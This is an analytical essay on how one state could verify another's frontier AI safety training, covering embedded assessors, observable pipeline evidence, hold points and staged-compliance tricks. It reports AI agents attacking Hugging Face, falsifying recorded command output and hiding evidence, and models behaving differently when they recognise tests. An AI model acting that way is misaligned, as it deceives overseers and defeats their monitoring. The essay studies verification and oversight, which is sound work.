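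| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Alignment tests that follow post-training | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | After redaction; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No length reported | Monitoring and debugging training runs | "Deep access" to models and systems | No terms reported | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

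### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Several AI safety researchers immediately objected that these terms fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said this matters because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. She also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work.

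Before OpenAI dismissed him, Tomek Korbak was its technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Mikita Balesni, another former OpenAI researcher, recalled outside auditors bargaining with the company over small improvements in access, even though Altman had already publicly promised far more. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each one different terms.

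OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. The company presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord on AI, which provides for independent assessment but not employee-level access.

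OpenAI's reply explains why it might start small, but Altman's promise was about access, and an assessor who needs permission to talk to most of the staff doesn't have an employee's access. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as a first step but objected that none of the four assessments is set up to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the objection that matters most for A and B, and B's inspectors would be there to do that checking. Among the arrangements announced in 2026, METR's at Anthropic comes closest to this, because it covers the company's practices as well as its models.

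### Suspecting the developer

In most of these assessments, the evaluators are investigating the model. Apollo wants to know whether a model would try to escape OpenAI's control, and presumably so does OpenAI. The company may dislike publicity and guard its secrets, but it has little reason to give Apollo a fake checkpoint. B's inspectors, by contrast, would suspect the developer and the government behind it. No reported scope at either company includes searching for undeclared training runs or checking that the tested checkpoint is the one later deployed. Even if every pilot goes smoothly, B would learn little about whether its inspectors could catch a host that cheats.

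No rival government sent any of these evaluators, so the pilots don't test foreign inspection either. Many of the evaluators come from the same small community of AI safety researchers as the staff they interview. If OpenAI limits the conversations of assessors it picked, A would surely be stricter with people who report to B. The pilots do show that a frontier developer can admit outsiders, give them equipment and keep working, at least when it wants them there.

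No evaluator has a reported duty to attend particular steps, either. METR can choose what to examine within OpenAI's reinforcement learning run, but the published terms do not require OpenAI to wait for METR before starting or changing a run. Much of the work is examining records and checkpoints that training has already produced, which is auditing rather than witnessing. Goodfire's monitoring of training runs may be closer to witnessing if its researchers watch live, but its purpose is to improve the training rather than to testify about it.

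Constant attendance would also take more people. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. Keeping a pair on duty, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, would take more than eight. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six people each, which is plenty for interviews and analysis but too few to keep two inspectors on duty at all times.

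Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Her warning applies fully to Apollo's four claims. It applies less to A and B, because their agreement would give an inspector a definite list of steps to check. No evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI is known to have such a list.

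## What an observer can see in an automated training pipeline

Even if A gave B's inspector access to every room, a desk, a login and a list of the agreed steps, the inspector would still need to see the real process, almost all of which happens inside computers. An inspector who watches a crew destroy a missile sees the missile itself, but one who watches a training run mostly sees a web page generated by the developer's own software. A's engineers could change what the page shows by changing that software. At each layer of the pipeline, it therefore matters whether the inspector observes the thing itself or a record produced by the host's programs.

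### From the machine hall to the test results

An inspector in the machine hall can directly observe the rows of cabinets, bundles of cable and cooling pipes, count the chips, and notice if someone wheels a cabinet away. Scher and Thiergart propose cameras to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests cameras that reveal tampering, like the IAEA's, and visits during construction to check that the building has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

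None of this shows what the chips are computing. Pre-training, safety training and running a customer's chatbot look much the same from the aisle. They draw power in different patterns, but Scher and Thiergart think it is probably difficult to identify a job from its power consumption when a state is trying to disguise it. Identifying jobs this way might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the power patterns of known jobs.

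Engineers rarely need to enter the hall. They start a training run from a laptop by sending it to a job scheduler, a program that decides which chips do what and when. The inspector sees a table that records each job's name, owner, number of chips and start time. Staff choose the names, so a job labelled "safety stage 2" could be anything.

The table is more useful for what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check the register, and the data centre then tries to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. This works best against large violations. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests took 500 chips for ten hours, it would use 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.07% of the total. The register would have to be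 extremely accurate for inspectors to notice a gap that small.

The inspector can also read the training code and the settings file, which identifies the starting checkpoint, the data, the number of steps and the learning rate. A competent reader can read a few hundred lines of settings in an afternoon, although the code behind them may run to millions of lines. The reader has to be careful, because a file could list the agreed safety data on line 40 and set its share of the training mix to zero on line 212.

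The inspector can read the file but can't see whether the chips are following it. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that could help. It would sit next to the AI chip and save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Inspectors can read at least some of the training data. If the agreed stage uses 50,000 written examples of good answers and each takes a minute to read, six inspectors could read them all in about a month. They could then say with confidence what was in the file, but they would need other evidence that the developer used it in the run.

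During the run, staff watch a graph of the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the training examples. In a healthy run, the loss falls quickly and then levels off. In reinforcement learning they watch the reward, which should rise. An experienced engineer can tell from these graphs that a run has crashed or that the model has stopped learning. But the numbers come from the host's logging software, and the graphs don't show which model is being trained or on what data. Training a model to refuse questions about weapons and training it to write sonnets could produce very similar curves.

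Reinforcement learning also produces transcripts. Each one records an episode, a single attempt at a task, and may include the instructions, the model's reasoning, the commands it ran and the score it received. An observer who reads fifty transcripts from the safety stage can see what kinds of request the model faced and which answers earned high scores. Reading them is probably as close as a person can get to watching safety training.

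A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is two terabytes of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. The inspector sees a file name, a size and a date, and staff can change the name and date. With their own equipment, the inspector can compare the fingerprints of two files to establish whether they are identical, but this does not show how the developer made either file.

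An inspector can judge more for themselves during the tests. They can read a question about nerve agents, read the answer and decide whether the model refused. But the answer arrives through the host's systems, and the inspector can't tell from the text which checkpoint produced it or whether a separate filter blocked something worse. A summary score is further removed from what happened, especially if another model did the grading.

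An unaided person can therefore confirm that chips were present and running, that staff launched something at a certain time, that the settings and data on the screen matched the agreement, and that some model gave certain answers. B mostly needs to know how these facts connect, which means knowing whether the job used those settings, whether it produced this checkpoint, and whether this checkpoint answered the questions. The inspector can't see any of these connections by watching, and for each one has to rely on the host's software or on equipment that the host doesn't control.

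### Ten million hours of reading

Suppose the safety stage includes ten million reinforcement-learning episodes of 20,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Each episode is about 15,000 words long and takes an hour to read at 250 words a minute. Reading them all would take one person more than 5,500 years at 1,800 working hours a year. Six inspectors who did nothing else for a year would read 10,800 episodes, or about 0.1% of the total.

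These numbers are illustrative, but a run a hundred times smaller would still take one person 55 years to read. The assumed reading speed is also high for transcripts, which can be full of code and error messages.

B may not need to read everything, because a random sample can reveal features that many episodes share. A mistake at Anthropic shows both how useful sampling could be and where it stops working. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the reward function, which scores the model's attempts, had access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. If the score depends on this reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks innocent, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions.

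The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research guesses that someone who checked 100 random examples of the reward function's exact inputs would probably have caught it, provided they knew what to look for. But a separate error in Opus 4.6 had affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. That would be fewer than 1,000 of the ten million episodes in the example, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly miss them. Redwood thinks even so few could plausibly have affected the model's behaviour.

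Anthropic's staff could have seen the larger error but missed it across several models. An inspector sitting beside them would probably have missed it too, and could have honestly testified that the run went as declared.

Redwood also suggests changing only the chain of thought in a batch of episodes and checking whether the scores change. If they do, the reward function is using the chain of thought. An inspector allowed to run a few experiments like this would probably learn more than one who watches graphs for weeks.

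### Three investigators at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the attack on Hugging Face and documents in detail the difficulties outsiders had in trying to reconstruct what had happened inside a frontier developer. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between late July and mid-August 2026. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming.

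The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models were involved;
- what instructions they had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they concealed their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test they were taking contributed.

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. It also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although it had publicly described related events from before and after that period. The agreement excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose during training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. The investigators therefore could not pursue the question about training, which is the closest to B's because B's inspectors would be there for the training.

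About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, and the investigators couldn't run it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's data systems, so they had to request datasets, which OpenAI's staff then assembled.

The transcripts the investigators first received were very incomplete. OpenAI supplied about 80 and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators checked the transcripts against a separate record of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that 15 of 100 randomly chosen messages were about the attack, but could trace only three of those 15 to an author in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained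 roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them the results of a simpler, broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new random sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and nearly all the rest to a particular agent.

This is encouraging for inspectors. By comparing two records of the same events, three outsiders discovered that they had less than a third of the evidence. But both records came from OpenAI, which helped with the check and then supplied most of what was missing. A developer that wanted to deceive B would try to make the two records match.

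A cooperative host can also hand over false records without knowing it. METR estimates that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the recorded output of some commands. The cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot once someone looked in the right place, but an earlier search for deception had missed them.

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens. Three people working twelve hours a day for six days have a total of 216 hours, which isn't enough to read two. They therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

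The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which contained some serious errors. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and one described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious.

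The investigators relied on Sol even though copies of it had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have detected any. METR thinks that a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people couldn't have covered so much material in the time available.

Before the first visit, METR had outlined a fuller investigation that would examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs had encouraged the misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. Resident inspectors would at least be on site for that long.

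### Giving the reading to AI

AI can read fast enough to cover all ten million episodes in the example, which total 200 billion tokens. By their last visit to OpenAI, the investigators could process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a model would read every episode in just over eight hours. This would cost $200,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, which a state can easily afford.

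B has to decide whose model reads the transcripts and where it runs. The investigators at OpenAI used OpenAI's model through OpenAI's systems. This is the simplest arrangement and probably the worst for B, because A could train its model to overlook certain things. If B brought its own best model to the site, it would put the weights on machines that a rival controls. If A sent the transcripts to B instead, B would learn a great deal about how A trains its models. Even OpenAI, which had invited METR in, allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of its models' reasoning in the public report.

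A model that anyone can download avoids some of these problems. The two states could confirm they have the same copy and run it on a computer they guard together. However, A could run the model on its own computers and test transcripts until it found some that the model misreads. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could check complex claims without revealing secrets, but they say this would require favourable developments in AI technology. They call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

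B's inspectors would also need to know how often the model makes mistakes. They could insert 200 doctored episodes among the real ones and count how many it flags. If it flags 190, they know it catches about 95% of problems like those, but they learn little about problems they didn't think of. They would also have to check its false alarms. If the model wrongly flags one harmless episode in a thousand, ten million episodes will produce 10,000 false alarms, which would take six inspectors most of a year at an hour each.

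AI is therefore more useful for finding violations than for showing that there were none. Inspectors can open an episode the model flags and check whether it was right, but they have to trust the model when it flags nothing.

### When AI systems do more of the research

Inspectors can also question staff. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, including claims about how a developer builds its models. But both depend on staff knowing what happened. An engineer who chose a setting can explain it, or contradict a colleague who explains it differently. As AI agents write more of the training code and start more of the runs, inspectors will meet more people who approved a change without studying it, and who could give honest but wrong answers about it.

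Redwood Research expects this to cause problems for developers too. It thinks current AI systems mainly try to do well in ways that someone might check, and so are likely to miss mistakes like the one at Anthropic. It also considers the possibility that future systems will deliberately undermine safety work.

Automation does have one advantage for an inspector, because an AI agent may leave a transcript of its reasoning, whereas human engineers don't usually write down why they changed a learning rate. But someone has to read those transcripts too, and they may not be reliable. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should treat their tools for observing these systems as critical to security. The two outsiders who spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring found several new vulnerabilities in it.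 If an agent altered the logs of a safety stage, A's staff might believe the logs and sincerely assure B that all was well.

Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. In 2024, they thought this was probably feasible for the systems of the time after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for future ones. Even with such systems, B would still have to verify how A had trained them.

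### Access to the model's internals

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators can no longer rely on a model's answers alone, mainly because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently. In an experiment on OpenAI's o3, researchers edited the model's chain of thought. When they removed passages where it speculated about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

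Models sometimes suspect they are being tested without writing it down. When Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview, it found written signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 0.8%, but its analysis of the model's internal activity found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%. A person or an AI reading only the transcripts would have missed most of this awareness.

Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have the unedited chain of thought, permission to train the model further, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Some developers can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, and Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. It suggests the most sensitive work could take place in protected, isolated environments. Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, but the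 o3 experiment is a good reason to take the argument seriously, because no one could have done that experiment just by watching.

This access would mainly make the agreed tests more informative for B, since the inspector could check whether the model passed only because it recognised the test. The inspector could also run the checkpoints from before and after the safety stage on the same questions and compare the activations. If they barely differed, the stage probably did very little. A large difference would show that the developer had changed the model, but not that it had used the agreed training.

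However, the inspector also sees activations as numbers on a screen. If A's software supplies them, they are another record from the host, and a person could not spot invented ones by eye. To rely on them, B would have to run the model on equipment that both sides trust. A would probably resist this, because a rival could learn far more from a model's internal activity than from watching A's engineers.

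## Hold points and witness points

Nobody can watch every hour of a training run that lasts for weeks, so A and B would have to agree in advance which moments B's inspector must attend and what happens if the inspector misses one. Heavy industry settles both questions in an inspection and test plan.

### Inspection and test plans

Suppose a workshop is building a pressure vessel for a refinery. Its plan is a table with one row for each step, from checking the steel to the final pressure test. The columns give the procedure that workers follow, the acceptance criterion (the result that counts as a pass), the record that the step leaves, and what each party does. The buyer and an independent inspector may have different roles in the same step. There are usually four kinds of point:

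- At a hold point, work stops until the inspector releases it in writing.
- At a witness point, the workshop tells the inspector when the step will happen and goes ahead whether or not the inspector comes.
- At a review point, the inspector reads a record, such as the steel maker's certificate, and doesn't need to attend.
- At a surveillance point, the inspector looks in on work in progress, often without notice, and nobody waits.

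The pressure test is a typical hold point. The workshop fills the vessel with water, raises the pressure well above the working level, and lets the inspector look for leaks. Workers may later cover the vessel with insulation, so this could be the last chance to see the welds clearly.

CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50* reproduces the 18 quality-assurance criteria for US nuclear plants, which date from 1970. Criterion X requires a job's documents to identify any required hold points, and work may not go past one without the consent of the applicant's representative. The applicant is the company that wants to build or run the plant, so the company's own representative releases the hold, not the regulator. The NRC's rules for storing spent fuel contain a nearly identical clause.

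Criterion X also covers products that inspectors can't properly check once they are finished. The company must then monitor the methods, equipment and people instead. If neither inspection nor monitoring is adequate alone, it must do both. A trained AI model is such a product, because inspectors can't tell from its weights how the developer trained it.

The NRC sets its own hold point for new reactors. Under Part 52 of the same regulations, a company's licence to build and run a reactor lists "inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria". For each promise about the design, the list gives the check the company will make and the result it must get. The company reports each completed item to the NRC, whose staff inspect a sample of the work. The company may not load fuel until the Commission finds that all the acceptance criteria are met. Until then, it can keep building at its own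 risk, even if earlier items are still open, and it must tell the NRC if new information undermines an item it reported as complete. The Commission made its finding for the Vogtle 3 reactor in Georgia in August 2022.

This model is attractive for A and B because the only long wait comes at the end. But B's inspector can't go back and look at a training run the way NRC staff can re-inspect a pipe, so B also needs some earlier points, mainly to collect evidence that would otherwise disappear.

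### When the inspector does not come

If the inspector misses a hold point, the crew waits or asks for a written waiver. A test at a witness point goes ahead at the time in the notice even if the inspector is absent, and the inspector can then only read the record afterwards. A workshop and its customer can accept this because both want the vessel delivered.

A and B could each exploit these rules. B could stall A's most important run by keeping its inspector at home if every step were a hold point. If every step were a witness point instead, A's developer could give the shortest notice allowed and schedule the decisive test for 3 a.m. on a public holiday, or run five tests in five buildings at once. A resident inspector makes both tactics harder, because B can't use travel problems as an excuse and the developer can't count on the inspector being too far away to arrive in time. This is probably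 the best reason to station inspectors at the site rather than send them for each step.

The agreement could also limit how long a hold lasts, say to four hours. If the inspector hadn't come by then, the developer could continue, but it would have to keep the checkpoint, settings and logs so that the inspector could ask for the step to be repeated. The four hours would not start if A had caused the absence, for example by refusing a visa or locking a door. The two states might argue about whose fault an absence was, but B would at least know that its inspector had missed the step. The access agreement would determine whether the inspector could legally make A's staff stop.

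Engineers can repeat part of a training run from a saved checkpoint, an advantage software has over steel. The repeat may not match the original exactly, because small rounding differences build up when chips do the arithmetic in a different order. A and B would have to agree on how close the match must be, and B would need some assurance about the computer that did the repeat.

### A plan for A's developer

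A plan for the agreement between A and B might look like this. The numbers are only examples.

| Step | Type of point | Evidence presented | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and recipe fixed | Hold | Safety data, training code and settings file | Contents match the agreement; inspector has fingerprinted each file |
| Post-training starts | Witness | Base model and the job as staff launch it | Data, code and settings match the fingerprints; inspector has fingerprinted the base model |
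| Selected checkpoints | Surveillance | Checkpoints, logs and transcripts from moments the inspector picks | Records agree with one another and with the settings |
| End of safety training | Hold | Final checkpoint and complete logs | Run completed the agreed number of steps; inspector has fingerprinted the checkpoint |
| Test set-up | Hold | Loaded model, questions, graders and filters | Fingerprint matches the final checkpoint; questions, graders and filters are as agreed |
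| Test run | Witness | Answers and scores as they arrive | Passing score on every agreed test; inspector agrees with the grader on at least 190 of 200 answers |
| Release, inside the company or outside | Hold | Model about to enter service, test report and list of unresolved faults | Fingerprint matches the tested model; no unresolved faults |
| Later updates | Review if the weights stay the same; hold if they change | Description of the change and the model's current fingerprint | Fingerprint is unchanged, or the new version has gone through the agreed training and tests |

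The plan has a hold point wherever a missed check would be hard to make up for later. If nobody checks which model the staff have loaded for the tests, the inspector won't be able to tell from the answers afterwards. The test run can be a witness point, because the answers stay on file and the inspector can ask for the test to be repeated. Checkpoints come under surveillance because staff who knew which ones the inspector would examine could keep only those in order.

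Compressing a model changes its fingerprint, so the developer would have to compress it before the inspector fingerprints the final checkpoint. Otherwise the released model would fail the check for a harmless reason, and inspectors might get used to accepting mismatches.

The plan must also cover failed tests. Under Appendix B, a company must keep a faulty part from being used by mistake and then, following a written procedure, accept, reject, repair or rework it. A's developer could retrain a model that failed and test it again, which is reasonable once or twice. But a bad model with a 10% chance of passing by luck on each attempt would have an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. B's inspector would therefore need a record of every attempt.

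### What a hold costs

At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $200,000 an hour, or $4.8 million a day. A 90-day run on the same chips would cost $432 million, so a one-day hold would add about 1.1% to the cost of the run. Four holds of four hours each would cost $3.2 million if every chip stood idle.

Most of the chips needn't stand idle, though. The inspector can check the data and recipe during pre-training. At the end of safety training, the chips can move to another job while the inspector fingerprints the checkpoint, which takes about 33 minutes for a two-terabyte checkpoint at one gigabyte a second. Test set-up usually involves only a fraction of the chips, and customers can keep using the old model while the new one waits for release. A hold would be expensive if it stopped a large run partway through, because engineers would have to unload the job and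 find other work for the chips at short notice. The plan includes no scheduled holds of that kind.

A developer can hold back one training run and keep working on others. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It had also tightened security in its research systems, which caused significant costs and delays.

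OpenAI evidently thought its new monitoring was worth paying for, though it estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. If the same 20% applied to all 100,000 chips in the example, the extra computation would cost $960,000 a day, a fifth of the cost of a one-day hold.

The developer may worry more about losing time to its rivals than about paying for idle chips. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers prove their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its own September pause as a reason for common standards. The agreement between A and B would ease this problem because B's developers would face the same holds. Some developers could still lose time to rivals if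 A released holds in an hour while B took a day, or if a developer in a third country had no holds.

### Where a model differs from a weld

Engineers can retrain a model in hours after it has passed inspection. Industry has a milder version of this problem, because welds normally stay as the welder left them, but workers do repair welds and replace parts. Appendix B requires tags, stamps or similar marks on items that have passed, where necessary to stop anyone accidentally skipping an inspection. A fingerprint can identify a model that has passed in the same way. If B's release applies to one fingerprint and not to a product name, a retrained model starts out unreleased. This works for changes the developer admits to, but detecting secret retraining after the inspector has left requires other evidence.

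*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for audits. It warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and says each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. OpenAI has made a weaker promise under EU rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider updating its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities. Six months would be far too long for B. The requirement to revise also depends on somebody deciding that capabilities have changed, whereas any retraining changes a fingerprint.

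Training stages also overlap, and a developer may train several versions of a model and merge them, so safety training may have no obvious end. The agreement could define the end as the last change to the weights before the tests, whatever its purpose. Any further training would then require new tests.

Another option is to place checks according to the amount of computation used. A forum post, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, describes an early version of OpenAI's safety policy, under which the company would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training computation (adjusted for more efficient training methods) doubled. This makes sense for pre-training, but a safety stage that added 2% to the total would almost never trigger a test. A and B would have to count post-training computation separately, perhaps with a check after each tenth of the agreed stage.

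Internal use often begins before public release, so the release hold has to cover it too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internally used models only in some cases, which is a good reason for A and B to mention internal use explicitly. Developers can hold a model back from their own staff. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes a mandatory alignment test that OpenAI introduced before wider internal use of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

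Even a hold before internal use would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were taking a test at the time. After the attack, OpenAI paused research-cluster jobs that let frontier models run code or use tools that could reach the internet, and assessed jobs individually before allowing them to resume. A and B could add a similar hold before the developer first gives a model such tools. This might be the most valuable hold for safety, but it would be one of the most disruptive, because much of reinforcement learning now depends on tools.

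The hardest difference to deal with is that engineers have had decades to agree on what counts as an acceptable weld, while AI researchers have no comparable agreement about models. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating models is at an early stage, so states may be unable to verify many important properties even if they know they have the right model. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would not cross a limit until they could monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough. He didn't say what the first limit would be or when it would apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He also didn't say how anyone would measure progress in monitoring, or who would verify it,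 according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

A and B can avoid much of this difficulty because they want to know whether the developer followed the procedure. Whether two fingerprints match and whether a run completed 40,000 steps or stopped early are yes-or-no questions. The two states can agree on a pass mark for the tests even if experts would disagree about what it should be. Both would have good reason to keep the criteria mechanical. If B's inspector could refuse a release because the model "seemed deceptive", A would suspect B of trying to slow it down, and might sometimes be right.

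With mechanical criteria, the inspector might have to release a model that worries everyone who has used it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed, among other problems, that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. A fixed pass mark might have allowed that release if the two states had set it too low.

### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a kind of hold on its own training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an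 "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, explains how a training run would be approved under OpenAI's safety guidelines. The documentation covers alignment training, the containment of models during training, and live monitoring. A member of another team then writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and the company must be ready to pause it if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case.

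The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. B could use some of their ideas as acceptance criteria. For example, automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, and developers should set thresholds for blocking a model that recognises tests too often.

OpenAI would release this hold itself. The nuclear industry's hold points are similar, since the company's own representative may release them. But Appendix B requires the people responsible for quality to have enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. At OpenAI, the head of research presumably cares a great deal about the schedule. The individual vetoes help, because the head of safety can stop a run alone, but all the reviewers work for the same company. In *Astra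 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues for vetoes at more levels, ideally including the board and technical staff. The nuclear company also can't load fuel until the NRC makes its own finding, and OpenAI's proposal has no equivalent.

OpenAI's September pause and its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra are reasonable evidence that a company will sometimes stop itself even when it has a lot to lose. They give B little reassurance, because A's government could order every reviewer at A's developer to approve a run, and B would see only their signatures.

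B's inspector could instead be an additional signatory to a process like OpenAI's, which already provides for auditors to have enough access to check the safety case. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might require international approval of safety cases, but they consider this hard to discuss while AI safety is so poorly understood. B's inspector could sign only to confirm that the developer had completed the agreed steps on the model being inspected, leaving the developer's own leaders to judge whether the safety case was convincing.

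## Decoy runs and staged compliance

Even if B's inspector attends every hold point, fingerprints every file and reports accurately, the report could be about the wrong model. The release certificate covers one set of weights, and B learns something from it only if A's developer goes on to use those weights in roughly the same conditions as the tests the inspector saw.

### Four ways to stage compliance

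In a parallel run, the inspector watches a decoy while the developer trains another version of the model elsewhere. The decoy is a real training run, but its purpose is to deceive the inspector.

Developers keep many checkpoints, including some from before safety training. A's developer could serve one of these under the approved model's name without running a second training programme.

In later alteration, the developer trains the approved model further after the inspector has left. In an unrepresentative test, the weights stay the same, but the developer might, for example, run the tests behind a strict filter and then switch the filter off for its own staff.

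| Deception | What the inspector can truthfully report | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | The agreed run took place | Chips or computing time that the declared work can't explain |
| Substituted checkpoint | This checkpoint passed | A different fingerprint in service |
| Later alteration | The model passed on that date | A fingerprint that has changed since |
| Unrepresentative test | The right weights passed | Measuring the model in ordinary use |

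Honest developers produce some of the same mismatches. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer maintains many models, including internal research models, preview versions for partners and versions tuned for particular customers. An audit can assess the flagship product correctly and still miss a riskier model elsewhere. A single checkpoint also behaves differently as staff change its instructions, filters and tools, and those settings can vary between groups of users or times of day.

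Some developers also remove safety training on purpose. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, it trained a version not to refuse requests, to find out how dangerous malicious users could make the model. METR (2025) reviewed the method. An inspector who found such a version might mistake it for a violation, and a developer could pass off a real violation as a safety experiment. The agreement should therefore require the developer to declare these versions in advance and say where they run.

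A cheat will target the weakest point, as with the six premises, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats a verification scheme as only about as strong as its weakest part. If B would catch a parallel run 95% of the time, a substituted checkpoint 90% of the time and a later alteration 20% of the time, B should expect to catch a competent cheat about 20% of the time.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

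The best-known example of an unrepresentative test is the Volkswagen emissions case. US emissions tests took place mainly in laboratories, where a driver ran the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

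A witness to the laboratory test would have seen a real Volkswagen, accurate instruments and a driver who followed the procedure, and their report would have been true. Better access to the laboratory wouldn't have helped much, because nothing improper happened there.

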